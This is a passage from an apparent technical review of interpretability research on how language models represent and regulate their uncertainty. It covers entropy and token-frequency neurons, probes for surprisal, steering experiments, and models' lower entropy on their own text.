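They defined a direction in the logits by taking the logarithm of each token's frequency $f_i$ and subtracting the average. Adding $\alpha$ times this direction to the logits $z_i$ gives

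$$p_i \propto e^{z_i} f_i^{\alpha}$$

If "the" were 100 times as common as "bread", an $\alpha$ of 0.5 would multiply the probability of "the" relative to "bread" by ten. Unlike a change in the divisor, this can change the ranking of tokens.

Stolfo and colleagues tested for these neurons much as they had for entropy neurons. They removed a neuron's contribution, but this time they restored the logits' original value along the frequency direction. Removing some last-layer neurons then had much less effect on the loss, which shows that those neurons acted largely through that direction. The researchers called them token frequency neurons and also found them in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1B.

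One example, neuron 23.417 in Pythia-410M, unexpectedly brought the prediction closer to the overall token frequencies by making common tokens less likely and rare ones more likely. Stolfo and colleagues attribute this to the model's tendency to predict common tokens even more often than their frequency warrants. The neuron increased entropy in ordinary text, but capping it increased entropy on repeated text, so its effect on confidence depends on the context.

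*Emergent Specialization* and *Distributed Specialization* (both 2025) build on this work. The first describes last-layer neurons that develop during training and disproportionately affect predictions of infrequent tokens. The second looked for such neurons in Pythia and GPT-2 models by removing neurons and measuring the change in loss. These neurons help to determine how likely a rare token is before it arrives. Rare tokens often have high surprisal, but this role does not give the model a signal afterwards that the token was unlikely, so the neurons should not be mistaken for detectors of surprise.

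### Post-training and models without normalisation

Post-training, which turns a model that continues text into an assistant, often changes how confident the model is. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) checked whether entropy neurons were responsible. They compared base and post-trained versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and identified ten entropy neurons in each version by their large weights and even effect on the logits. Eight to ten of these neurons were the same in both versions, and their weights had hardly changed. They conclude that entropy neurons cannot explain the difference in confidence.

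That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the evidence supports. The comparison covered only the weights of these neurons, not their activations or the effects of removing them. Post-training could change the earlier layers so that the same neurons become active at different places in the text. The result still makes it unlikely that post-training works by building a new set of entropy neurons.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested the mechanism by removing the normalisation it relies on. They replaced the divisor in each of GPT-2's normalisation steps with a fixed number, one step at a time, and fine-tuned the model in between. The resulting models predicted text almost as well as before. Fixing any of the three main entropy neurons at its average activation increased the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect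 in the version without normalisation.

The explanation predicts this, because with a fixed divisor, anything written into the null space cannot affect the logits. The altered GPT-2 Medium was also more confident, with an average entropy of 2.53 nats instead of 2.86, and its probabilities matched its accuracy less well. Disabled entropy neurons may partly explain this, but Baroni and colleagues think the change is too large for them to be the only cause. Removing normalisation affects every layer, and even ordinary fine-tuning weakened the neurons' effect in a comparison model.

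### A direction that tracks entropy

Information in a network can be spread over many neurons, so neurons are not always the best unit to study. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild hidden states from a large set of components, called latents, with only a few active at a time. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder trained on the last layer of Gemma 2 2B to study latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens. Some researchers had suspected that these latents were a by-product of training the autoencoder.

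The latents strongly aligned with the null space were 0.4% of all latents but 40% of the frequently active ones. Two of them point in opposite directions, and their combined activation correlated strongly with the entropy of the model's prediction. Removing the information along this direction lowered the entropy, and the effect was much smaller when the researchers kept the divisor fixed. So this direction tracks entropy and helps control it, largely through the same mechanism as entropy neurons.

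This late in the network, the correlation alone would be weak evidence that the model uses this direction, but the intervention provides further evidence. Removing other latents in the null space hardly changed entropy, so a component that writes into this space doesn't necessarily regulate confidence. Sun and colleagues suggest that some of these latents may be involved in attention sinks, where attention heads focus on a token such as the first one when there is nothing useful to attend to.

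### Copying from a prompt

If entropy neurons hold back confidence in repeated text, removing them might make a model copy its prompt more often. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) tested this with prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". A model could answer "Italy" (copied from the prompt), "France" (learned in training), or something else.

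The effect was real but small. When Tighidet and colleagues fixed 12 entropy neurons in Phi-1.5 at their average activation, the model switched to copying on 2.5% of the prompts where it had originally given neither the copied nor the learned answer, compared with 0.3% when they fixed random neurons instead. Llama-3-8B switched on 6.2% of such prompts. But Phi-1.5 switched to copying on only 0.4% of the prompts where it had originally answered from its training, compared with 0.2% for random neurons. In Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B, the overall number of changed answers differed less clearly from the random comparisons.

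These changes also show that "entropy neuron" is an approximate label. The researchers always took the model's most likely token, and rescaling the logits alone cannot change which token that is, so the neurons must have affected the ranking too. The neurons' typical features vary between models. In Llama-3-8B, the neurons with the most even effect on the logits had relatively small weights, so searching for large weights would have missed them.

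Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *INTRYGUE*, studied a more practical kind of copying, in which a model answers a question using a document supplied with it. Entropy is a popular way to flag answers that the document doesn't support, but they found that it did this poorly. They suspected that induction heads both lower entropy, by helping the model find the answer in the document, and raise it, by activating entropy neurons.

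They found evidence for both effects. They took cases where the model answered correctly while its induction heads were very active, and fixed the five strongest heads at their average output. This raised entropy and made the correct answer less likely, so overall the heads had been increasing confidence. Fixing the heads also tended to reduce the activation of entropy neurons in all three models they tested. Fixing the entropy neurons at their average activation lowered entropy, while fixing random neurons the same way barely changed it.

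Kuleshova and colleagues then built a warning score that takes the entropy and lowers it when induction heads are active. They measured its performance by the chance that an unsupported answer scores higher than a supported one, where 50% is no better than guessing. For Llama-2-13B answering questions, that chance was 62% with entropy alone and 73% with the new score. However, induction head activity alone was also a good guide to whether the document supported an answer, so the improvement doesn't show that entropy neurons caused the poor performance of entropy alone.

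### What later tokens could read

These experiments show that some models have components that regulate how confident the model is in the next token. They are stronger evidence that models use information about their own uncertainty than decoding that information would be.

However, a component that controls entropy is not necessarily a good measure of it. When text repeats, the activation of neuron 11.2378 rises while the entropy of the prediction falls, so treating the activation as a measure of uncertainty would wrongly suggest that the model is less certain on the second copy. The pair of latents in Gemma is a better measure, but it summarises a prediction that is already almost finished.

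Neither can serve as a record of surprise, since later tokens can't read the last layer's output. An entropy neuron affects later tokens only by influencing which token gets sampled. Neuron 22.2882, which lowers entropy in GPT-2 Medium, is a partial exception because it sits one layer before the last, so attention in the last layer can read its output from later positions.

The signals that activate entropy neurons are more promising, because some of them arise earlier. In GPT-2 Small, the signal of repetition starts in layers 5 and 6 and seems to pass through layers 8 to 10, so the model can use it when processing later tokens. It might even help a model detect that someone had replaced a word in the middle of a repeated passage, because the induction heads would no longer find a match at the next position and the signal would probably weaken. But it wouldn't be a general measure of surprise,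 because it wouldn't register an unexpected word in a passage that doesn't repeat anything.

A more general signal might still feed into the same neurons. A model would benefit from lowering its confidence after an unexpected token, since such a token suggests that it has misjudged the text. Entropy neurons could make that adjustment if an earlier layer represented how unexpected the token was. None of these studies tested whether the neurons respond to the surprisal of the latest token. A test would need to compare their activations after expected and unexpected tokens where the model is otherwise equally uncertain about the next token. It would also need to find the earlier component responsible and show that removing it stops the response.

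## Reading uncertainty and token-level loss from hidden states

Entropy neurons could respond to an unexpected token only if an earlier layer encoded that it was unexpected. Researchers can look for this information with probes, which have recovered several kinds of uncertainty from language models. But few studies have tried to recover the surprisal of a token the model has already read.

### How to train and score a probe

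Suppose a researcher wants to know whether layer 12 of a model contains the surprisal of the latest token. They run the model over a large amount of text, save the hidden state $h_i$ at layer 12 for each token, and calculate that token's surprisal $y_i$ from the model's output at the previous position. A linear probe multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results. Ridge regression, a common way to choose the weights, minimises

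$$\sum_i (y_i - w \cdot h_i - b)^2 + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The second term penalises large weights, so the probe is less likely to fit chance patterns in its training text. Training the probe doesn't change the language model.

The researcher then scores the probe's predictions $\hat{y}_i$ on new text:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the probe did no better than always guessing the average. For yes-or-no targets, the usual measure is the AUC, the chance that the probe scores a random "yes" case higher than a random "no" case. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC is useful when one answer is rare. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether transplanting a hidden state into another run would lead the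 model to the right answer, which happened only 17% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B. A probe that always predicted failure would have been 83% accurate, but its AUC would have been 0.5.

A probe must be tested on text separate from its training text. Hidden states from the same passage resemble each other, so a probe can score well by recognising a passage it has seen. The same paper therefore split its data by question, so that no probe was tested on a chain of reasoning that had supplied some of its training data.

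A probe should also beat a predictor that uses only the words. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used probes on Llama 3.1 8B to identify which capabilities a user's request required. On requests with misleading wording, the probes were right 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for classifiers based on word counts, short word sequences or a separate model's sentence embeddings. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes to predict tokens several steps ahead and compared them with a baseline that used only how common each token was.

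### The coming token and the token just received

The final hidden state determines the entropy of the next-token distribution, so it is unsurprising that this entropy can be decoded from late layers. We should also expect some success from middle layers, because researchers using the tuned lens found partly formed predictions there in many models.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained ridge probes on the middle layer of eight models, including GPT-2, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They trained the probes on Wikipedia articles, and on held-out articles the probes predicted next-token entropy with an $R^2$ of 0.62 to 0.76. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026) links next-token entropy to curvature, a single number that measures how sharply the path of hidden states bends from one token to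 the next.

Delisle and Tan also tried to predict the surprisal of the coming token. The scores were lower, from 0.20 to 0.55, as they should be, because the hidden state cannot contain information about which token will turn up. If the model's probabilities are accurate, a probe can do no better than predict the expected surprisal, which is the entropy. The highest possible score is then

$$R^2_{\max} = \frac{\text{Var}(H)}{\text{Var}(S)}$$

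Suppose half the positions in a text are like the tea example, with an entropy of 0.87 nats, and at the other half the model predicts the next token correctly and with certainty. A probe that read the entropy perfectly would have an $R^2$ of 1 for entropy but only 0.34 for surprisal. The rest of the variation in surprisal comes from the unpredictable choice among "tea", "coffee", "cocoa" and "bread".

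This limit doesn't apply to the surprisal of a token the model has already received, because both the prediction and the token that followed are fixed. But the model can't access the finished prediction when it processes later tokens. If a probe can decode this surprisal, the model must have kept part of that prediction or computed from the text how unusual the token was, unless the probe is relying on something that only correlates with surprisal.

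### The average surprisal of a sentence

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, probed for a quantity made up entirely of past surprisals. At each token, the target was the average log-probability of all the tokens in the sentence so far, including the current one:

$$\tilde{\ell}_t = \frac{1}{t} \sum_{i=1}^{t} \log p(w_i \mid w_{<i})$$

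This quantity is the negative of the average surprisal. Wang and colleagues trained ridge probes on ordinary sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* and Project Gutenberg books. They tested the probes on very different material, pooled from three grammar benchmarks, BLiMP, CoLA and SyntaxGym. About half of the benchmark sentences are ungrammatical, such as "The cats licked itself." One probe took the hidden state at every token as input, and another took only the hidden state at the last token of each sentence. All six models were base models, which have had no post-training.

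| Model | Layer | $R^2$, every token | $R^2$, last token only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 16 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 of 32 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8 of 26 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 18 of 42 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 14 of 32 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 15 of 32 | 0.69 | 0.51 |

These are fairly high scores for a linear probe on unfamiliar text, but they are hard to compare between models because $R^2$ depends on how much the target varies. Gemma-2-2B has the highest score in the table, but its probe's typical error works out at 1.8 nats, compared with 0.9 for Llama-3.1-8B, because Gemma's average log-probabilities varied about five times as much as Llama's.

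The last-token result is more telling because the last token is usually a punctuation mark, which reveals very little about how surprising the sentence was. The hidden state there must therefore contain information about the earlier words. The model might have accumulated their surprisals as it processed the sentence, or it might have estimated from the whole sentence how ordinary the wording was. Any surprisals accumulated by layer 11 of Llama-3.1-8B would have been rough, because they came from early versions of the model's predictions.

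A probe could predict a sentence's average surprisal well from general features of the sentence and still miss a single inserted word, so the result doesn't show that the model represents which word was unexpected. If one word in a ten-token sentence has a surprisal 8 nats above normal, the average rises by only 0.8 nats. G. and Lindsey looked for the surprisal of the latest token alone by sorting hidden states into bins, and ran steering experiments to test whether the model uses what they found.

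### What else the probe could be reading

Rare words tend to have high surprisal, as do the opening words of a text, which the model has little context to predict. A probe for surprisal might therefore be detecting word frequency or position. Wang and colleagues report no control for either in this regression, although they mention that sentence length and word frequency affect string probabilities.

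Delisle and Tan also examined three of the models in the table, Llama-3.1-8B and the two Gemmas. In all three, probes recovered the logarithms of the current token's frequency and position with an $R^2$ of at least 0.93. Even a linear probe could use this information to assign each word roughly its typical surprisal, regardless of context.

Delisle and Tan's results show that position can inflate these scores. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest score for the surprisal of the next token, 0.55. When they removed the direction along which its hidden states vary most, the score fell to 0.19. In this model, that direction mainly marks the first position in the text, so much of the original score probably came from detecting where an article began. Some random directions had an $R^2$ of about 0.32 because they overlapped with that dominant direction, while random directions that didn't overlap with it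 scored almost zero.

One safeguard is to skip the start of each text, as the curvature study did with the first six tokens. To test for a sentence's average surprisal, researchers could first predict it from the sentence's length and the frequency of its words, then check how much adding the hidden states improves the prediction.

The effect of topic is harder to remove. A passage full of technical terms may have high surprisal throughout, so any sign of the subject matter would help a probe predict surprisal. The model is also likely to be uncertain about what comes next in such a passage. A probe trained on past surprisal could therefore be reading the entropy of the next-token distribution, which the model has to compute anyway.

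The probe might also learn for itself how words relate to surprisal. In the earlier example, someone inserts "wrong" after "You're absolutely". If the hidden state at "wrong" encoded both "absolutely" and "wrong", a flexible probe with enough training data could learn that this pair is unusual, even if the model didn't represent it as unusual. This would be difficult for a linear probe, which can add up evidence from each word but can't easily represent their combination. Researchers could check how much information about these words the hidden state contains with the method in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024), which trained linear probes to identify neighbouring tokens from a single hidden state.

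Even a well-controlled probe may be measuring how predictable a text is to language models in general. Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, compared the probabilities that different models gave to words people had used to complete sentences. The final probabilities from Pythia-160M and GPT-2 had a correlation of 0.92, although they developed differently across the two models' layers. A useful control would test whether one model's hidden states predict another model's surprisal. If Llama's hidden states predicted Gemma's surprisal as accurately as Llama's own, the probe's success would not be evidence that Llama tracks its own predictions. This matters for authorship because text that is predictable to every model could have come from any of them.

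The most direct test would compare the same word at the same position after contexts that make it expected or unexpected, so that the probe could not use word frequency or position. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Delisle and Tan report this comparison.

Hidden states also carry information about grammaticality that surprisal does not fully capture. In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained probes to recognise sentences that they had damaged by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. On BLiMP, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences with an AUC of 0.76, compared with about 0.6 for the model's string probabilities. The probes did worse than string probabilities at spotting sentences that were grammatical but implausible, such as "The actor won the battle." Across models and benchmarks, the correlation between probe scores and log-probability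 was only 0.09 to 0.47. A model that detected a clumsy insertion could therefore be relying on broken grammar instead of surprisal.

### Ignorance and inherent unpredictability

A model can be uncertain because it lacks knowledge or because many continuations are reasonable. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) give the example of "Vänern is the largest lake in", which has essentially one correct continuation, and "Vänern is", which has many. They told the two kinds of uncertainty apart by comparing LLaMA 7B with the larger LLaMA 65B. If the 7B model was uncertain about the next token but the 65B model was confident, they treated the uncertainty as a lack of knowledge, and if both were uncertain, they treated the text as unpredictable.

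The probes had to predict the larger model's entropy from the smaller model's hidden states. The smaller model doesn't compute this quantity as part of its output, but the two models' entropies are strongly correlated, so a probe could do well by relying on the smaller model's own entropy. To limit this, Ahdritz and colleagues trained separate probes for narrow ranges of the smaller model's entropy, such as 2 to 3. They also balanced the data so that any given token came just before the prediction equally often in both classes. As baselines, they tried to make the same prediction from the smaller model's entropy alone, and from the hidden state before the first layer, which contains little more than the identity of the latest token.

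The probes reached an AUC above 0.9, and those trained on Wikipedia articles still scored above 0.8 on code. The Wikipedia articles were newer than the LLaMA models' training data, so the larger model couldn't have memorised them. The researchers made the task easier by keeping only cases where the larger model's entropy was either close to zero or in the same range as the smaller model's.

These are stronger controls than in most probing studies, but they don't rule out every shortcut. Ahdritz and colleagues noticed that the larger model tended to be confident about dates, people's names and technical vocabulary when the smaller one was not. A probe could have learned that larger models are usually confident about such words, without detecting any signal that the smaller model lacked the relevant knowledge. The probe's success on code makes a shortcut specific to Wikipedia less likely. The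 larger model's confidence is also only a stand-in for the truth, since that model has gaps in its own knowledge.

### Whether the model knows the answer

In earlier work on whole answers, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) trained models to predict, before writing anything, whether they would answer a question correctly. Kadavath and colleagues called the predicted probability P(IK), for "probability that I know", and read it from an extra output at the end of the question. They also tried training models to state the probability in words, but saw no major gains in early experiments. According to Ahdritz and colleagues, P(IK) remained accurate on unfamiliar kinds of question, especially in larger models, and tended to rise when the prompt contained helpful hints.

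Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned the language model itself rather than only training a probe. Good predictions from this method show that a model can learn to estimate its own accuracy, but not that its hidden states contained the estimate before fine-tuning.

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) continued this work with linear probes. The researchers sampled 20 answers to each question and measured P(IK) as the share that were correct. They took hidden states from several positions, including the end of the prompt, the last token of the answer and the token just after it. They used the third token of the question as a control, since most of the question comes after it.

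They compared the probes with a baseline that combined the correctness of the first answer, its average log-probability and two other measures of confidence. A second baseline, which used only word statistics and the lengths of the question and answer, was barely better than chance at predicting whether the model would accept its answer on checking it, change the answer, or get it right the second time (AUCs of 0.56 to 0.59). So simple differences in vocabulary and length can't explain much of what probes might find about these outcomes.

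### Spread over meanings

As in the earlier *Hamlet* example, ordinary entropy can be high when a model is only choosing between phrasings. Semantic entropy avoids this by counting meanings. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, sampled ten answers to each question and grouped together those that implied each other, as judged by a second language model. The semantic entropy is

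$$H_{\text{SE}} = -\sum_k p(C_k) \log p(C_k)$$

where $p(C_k)$ is the share of answers in group $k$. If seven answers mean Paris and three mean Lyon, the semantic entropy is 0.61 nats, however many ways there are of wording them.

Kossen and colleagues trained linear probes to predict whether semantic entropy was high or low from a single hidden state, taken either just before the answer or at its end. They tested five models, including Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-70B, on four sets of questions. The probes worked at both positions. Predicting semantic entropy is more informative than decoding the first token's entropy, because semantic entropy depends on whole answers and no fixed step at the end of the network computes it.

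They also compared these probes with ones trained to predict whether an answer was correct. The semantic entropy probes identified wrong answers better on unfamiliar sets of questions, although sampling ten answers and calculating their semantic entropy worked better still. Kossen and colleagues suggest that semantic entropy is easier to decode because it is a property of the model, whereas correctness also depends on facts outside it. The result on unfamiliar sets of questions makes it less likely that the probes had only learned which topics produce varied answers. A baseline using only the wording of the questions would test this more directly.

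*SEReDeEP* (2025) adapted the approach to models that answer from retrieved documents. *Beyond Tokens* (2026) trained a predictor for the probability of one particular meaning, which is closer to surprisal. One could estimate this probability by generating many continuations and counting how many mean the same as the sentence in question. The predictor is instead trained to estimate it from hidden states that the model computed with the sentence already in its context. The negative logarithm of this estimate would be a kind of surprisal for meanings. It might show that a reply said something the model was unlikely to say, even if each word followed naturally from the last.

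### From decoding to use

Better controls can narrow down what a probe reads, but they can't show that the model uses that information. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) combined probes with an intervention. The researchers gave Qwen3-1.7B sequences generated by a simple random process and used linear probes to decode the predictions that basic methods would make, such as guessing the next symbol from the current one. They then replaced the decoded part of the hidden state with its counterpart from another run and measured how often the model's behaviour changed as expected. They did this at each layer and position to see where the decoding and intervention results agreed.

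The equivalent test for past surprisal would alter only the decoded component at a token and leave the text unchanged. If the model uses that component as a measure of surprise, its later predictions should change as though the token had been more or less expected.

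## Experiments that change the surprise of the latest token

G. and Lindsey ran a version of this test on Llama-3.1-70B. They first ended the same text with more or less surprising tokens and measured the entropy of the next prediction. Then they kept the text the same and pushed the hidden states towards the model's usual state after a surprising token. Greater surprise raised entropy in both experiments. They also found that large post-trained models are less uncertain when reading their own text than when reading other models' text, and suggest that the response to surprise is part of the reason.

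### Sorting hidden states into bins

G. and Lindsey looked for a representation of surprise without training a probe. They ran the model over text, saved the hidden state at each token, and sorted these states by the token's surprisal. They split the states into bins of equal size and averaged each bin to get what they call a centroid. With 20 bins, for example, one centroid comes from the least surprising 5% of tokens and another from the most surprising 5%.

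They did the same for seven other quantities, such as the entropy of the model's upcoming prediction and the surprisal of the token one position earlier. They also compared three settings: the base model on web pages, the instruct model (the post-trained version) on the same pages, and the instruct model on its own replies in chat format.

In each setting, the centroids formed a curve ordered from the lowest values to the highest. This was already true at layer 21, about a quarter of the way through the network. In the base model, the curves kept a similar shape from about layer 10 to layer 60.

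The interventions are more important than the curves, because an ordered curve is only modest evidence that the model represents surprise. Averaging many hidden states can reveal a pattern too faint to detect in any one of them, and, as with probes, word frequency could produce a similar curve.

### Trying different tokens in the same text

In the token-substitution test, G. and Lindsey started from a fixed text, for which the model's next-token distribution has entropy $H$. They appended one token with surprisal $S$ and measured the entropy $H'$ of the following prediction, then repeated this with other tokens in its place, using 20 different ranks in each text. In one text, for example, they compared the most likely next word, "were", with the less likely "lived" and "built". They ran the instruct model on 20 chat prompts and 50 web passages, and the base model on the same web passages.

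The results roughly fitted a straight line:

$$\frac{H' - H}{H} \approx a \cdot \frac{S - H}{H} + b$$

The left side is the proportional change in entropy. The fraction on the right is the excess surprisal divided by the entropy, and it is zero when the token's surprisal equals its expected value. $a$ measures how strongly entropy responds to excess surprisal, and $b$ is the proportional change in entropy after a token with zero excess surprisal.

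The value of $a$ was similar in all three conditions, but $b$ was near zero on web text for both models and strongly negative in chat. The table below applies the formula to the earlier tea example, using invented values of 0.2 for $a$ and either 0 or −0.5 for $b$. The entropy before the token arrives is 0.87 nats.

| Token that arrives | Relative excess surprisal | New entropy if $b = 0$ | New entropy if $b = -0.5$ |
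|---|---|---|---|
| tea | −0.59 | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| coffee | 0.85 | 1.02 | 0.58 |
| cocoa or bread | 2.45 | 1.30 | 0.86 |

When a model samples from its own unaltered distribution, excess surprisal averages zero, so the average change in entropy depends only on $b$. In the table, average entropy stays at 0.87 nats if $b$ is 0 and falls to 0.44 nats if $b$ is −0.5.

With $b$ near zero, the formula also fits the drift described earlier, in which the base model's entropy fell as it wrote at low temperatures but stayed flat at a temperature of 1. *Mirostat* (2020) similarly found that the surprisal of the smallest GPT-2's text kept falling when the software sampled from only the top few tokens, and kept rising when it allowed very unlikely ones. The substitution test largely avoids repetitive text as a problem because its texts differ by only one token.

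The base model responded to surprise about as strongly as the instruct model, so post-training doesn't seem to have created the response. It may have added the negative $b$, however. G. and Lindsey attribute the negative $b$ to the chat format, but all 20 chat measurements came from the end of the prompt, so the appended token was always the first token of a reply. Many replies are possible at that point, and almost any first word narrows the choice. The web passages were not limited to the start of a text. Entropy also couldn't keep falling this way for long, because a model that halved its entropy at every token would have less than a thousandth of it left after ten tokens. Repeating the test in the middle of replies would show how much of the negative $b$ comes from the chat format and how much from the position.

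The meaning of $a$ is also uncertain. After "She drank a cup of bread", what comes next is hard for anyone to guess. Entropy may rise because the text is harder to continue, even if the model keeps no record that "bread" was unlikely. To rule this out, an experiment must change the model's internal surprise while keeping the words the same.

### Steering along the surprise directions

To make that change, G. and Lindsey steered the hidden states in layers 0 to 39 towards the centroid of a chosen surprise bin. If $c_k$ is the centroid for bin $k$ and $\bar{c}$ is the mean, the steered hidden state is

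$$h' = h + \lambda (c_k - \bar{c})$$

They set $\lambda$ to 0.5, which moves the hidden state by half the distance between the mean and the centroid. They sorted the texts into groups of ten by how uncertain the model had been beforehand, and tried centroids from the base model and from the instruct model's own replies.

Steering towards high-surprise centroids raised the entropy of the output, and steering towards low-surprise centroids lowered it. Across a range of bins, entropy changed by roughly as much as the range itself.

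The fall in entropy is especially informative because merely disrupting the computation is unlikely to make a model more certain. This is the best evidence so far that a language model uses something like a measure of its own surprise.

It is less clear exactly what the direction encodes. The hidden state entering the first layer depends on little more than the token's identity, so a surprise centroid there can only reflect which words tend to be surprising. Steering at that layer could push the model towards its state after a rare word. Surprising tokens are also more common in passages where the model was already uncertain, so the centroids must mix surprise with general uncertainty. G. and Lindsey also calculated centroids for excess surprisal. It would be a cleaner test to steer with those, and only in layers high enough for the model to have compared the token with a prediction.

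The fitted line could provide a stricter test. Multiplying it through by $H$ gives

$$H' - H \approx a(S - H) + bH$$

so one extra nat of surprisal should add $a$ nats of entropy. If the surprise direction accounts for the whole response, steering by the equivalent of one nat should have the same effect. G. and Lindsey compared only whether entropy rose or fell. If steering changed entropy much more than a naturally surprising token does, the direction would probably include something besides surprise.

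### Entropy directions have almost no effect

G. and Lindsey ran a similar test with the centroids for the entropy of the coming prediction, taken from the instruct model's own replies. If these directions controlled the output's entropy, steering towards a centroid one nat higher would raise the output's entropy by about one nat, a slope of 1. The measured slopes were 0.011 on chat texts and 0.035 on web pages.

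| | Surprise directions | Entropy directions |
|---|---|---|
| Layers steered | 0 to 39 | 4 to 20 |
| Strength $\lambda$ | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Texts | ten at each level of initial entropy | eight chat and eight web |
| Change in output entropy | about the size of the bin range | 0.04 nats (chat) and 0.06 nats (web) across 0.93 nats of bins |

This makes sense if the entropy direction tracks the model's entropy but later layers don't use it when they set the logits. Changing the activations along this direction would then leave the entropy unchanged.

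However, the two tests differ in more than the steering direction. The entropy test used three times the strength but left out layers 21 to 39, where steering might have had more effect. Later layers could also have reversed changes made at or before layer 20. To show that surprise matters and entropy doesn't, the researchers would need to steer both in the same layers and by comparable amounts.

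The null result applies only to one set of directions in the lower layers of one model. Entropy directions can affect output in other circumstances. In the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, as described earlier, removing a direction that tracked entropy made the model more confident. G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, changed Llama's answers about authorship by steering along a direction based on the entropy of a later prediction.

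G. and Lindsey don't know how a representation of surprise changes the output's entropy. If entropy neurons are involved, fixing them at their average activation should weaken the effect of steering along the surprise directions.

### Whether own text has separate directions

G. and Lindsey also report that the model represents surprise and entropy along different directions when the text is its own. The paper gives several similarity figures that seem to conflict, partly because they come from different comparisons. Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) ignores direction and measures how closely two sets of points match in shape, on a scale from 0 to 1.

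| Settings compared | Layers | Cosine similarity | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model on web pages, instruct model on its own replies | all 80 | near 0 | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Base model on web pages, instruct model on its own replies | 21 | −0.06 to −0.38 | at least 0.79 for six quantities, 0.16 and 0.23 for two |
| Base model on web pages, instruct model on web pages | 21 | 0.33 to 0.74 for seven quantities, 0.07 for one | low (0.19) for only one quantity |

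The positive cosines therefore come from two models reading the same web pages, and don't contradict the others. The near-zero and slightly negative cosines describe the same settings over different layers, so both can be right. The CKA figures are harder to reconcile, because the shapes would have to match much better at layer 21 than at most other layers, and the paper doesn't explain why they would. A high CKA is also not very impressive, because any two fairly straight curves with similarly spaced points will have one.

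The negative cosines may result from how the researchers centred the centroids. They subtracted an average, then compared centroids with the same value in nats. An entropy of half a nat is high for Llama's own replies but low for web text. If they subtracted each setting's own average, the half-nat centroid would lie on the high-entropy side of the average for replies and on the low-entropy side for web text. The cosine would then be negative even if both settings used the same direction. Comparing two models on the same web pages would largely avoid this problem, and those cosines were positive.

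In a control experiment, G. and Lindsey kept the instruct model and chat format but replaced the assistant's replies with ones from Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct. The directions for Llama's own replies and for Qwen's were still nearly perpendicular. This is somewhat reassuring, because typical entropies should be closer in this comparison, though probably not equal. But a 3B model's replies differ from a 70B model's in quality, so the control doesn't show that authorship itself separates the directions. Replies from a model as capable as Llama would be a better comparison.

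### Lower entropy on a model's own text

The paper's most striking entropy figures compare very different kinds of text. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat replies, which means the next token was almost certain, and 1.74 nats on web pages, which is equivalent to choosing among about six equally likely tokens. People wrote most of those web pages, on many subjects, and the model read them without the chat format. The gap could therefore be just as large even if the model could not tell its own text from anyone else's.

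A better comparison holds the questions and format constant. G. and Lindsey gave 20 questions, such as "How do vaccines work?", to the instruct versions of five models: Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B, Gemma-2-27B, DeepSeek-67B and Yi-1.5-34B. Each model then read the replies from all five models, placed in the assistant's turn, and the researchers measured its average entropy. Every model had lower entropy on its own replies than on any other model's.

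The lower entropy must depend on the match between the model reading the text and the model that wrote it. If Llama had just written more predictable replies than the others, all five models should have had their lowest entropy on Llama's text, but they did not.

It isn't mathematically necessary either. At any given point in a text, tokens from another source are on average at least as surprising to a model as they are to that source. Entropy doesn't have to follow this rule, because the model computes it before the next token arrives, so something about the earlier text must make the model more confident.

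Llama's entropy was lowest on its own text whether the replies appeared in the assistant's turn, in the user's turn, or with no chat format. The gap between its own text and other text was largest in the assistant's turn. The base version of Llama showed almost no gap on the same texts, but the instruct version had written the replies labelled as Llama's, so this result doesn't show that the base version can't distinguish its own writing.

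### Model size and training stage

G. and Lindsey repeated the comparison with two or three instruct models at each of four sizes. At around 2B parameters, models had about the same entropy on their own text as on the five models' replies, or slightly more. As size increased, entropy on their own text became relatively lower, and the gap reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at around 70B. The difference between chat replies and web pages was much larger, at 1.72 nats, although that figure compares medians and the 70B figures compare averages. The paper's abstract describes entropy on a model's own text as three to four times lower across size classes, which doesn't fit the matched results for the smallest models.

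The trend with model size may partly reflect which models wrote the comparison texts. The 2B models read their own replies and replies from models with 27B to 72B parameters. If small models write less coherently, their own text would be harder to predict, which could hide any advantage a model gets from having written it. Replies from other 2B models would make a fairer comparison.

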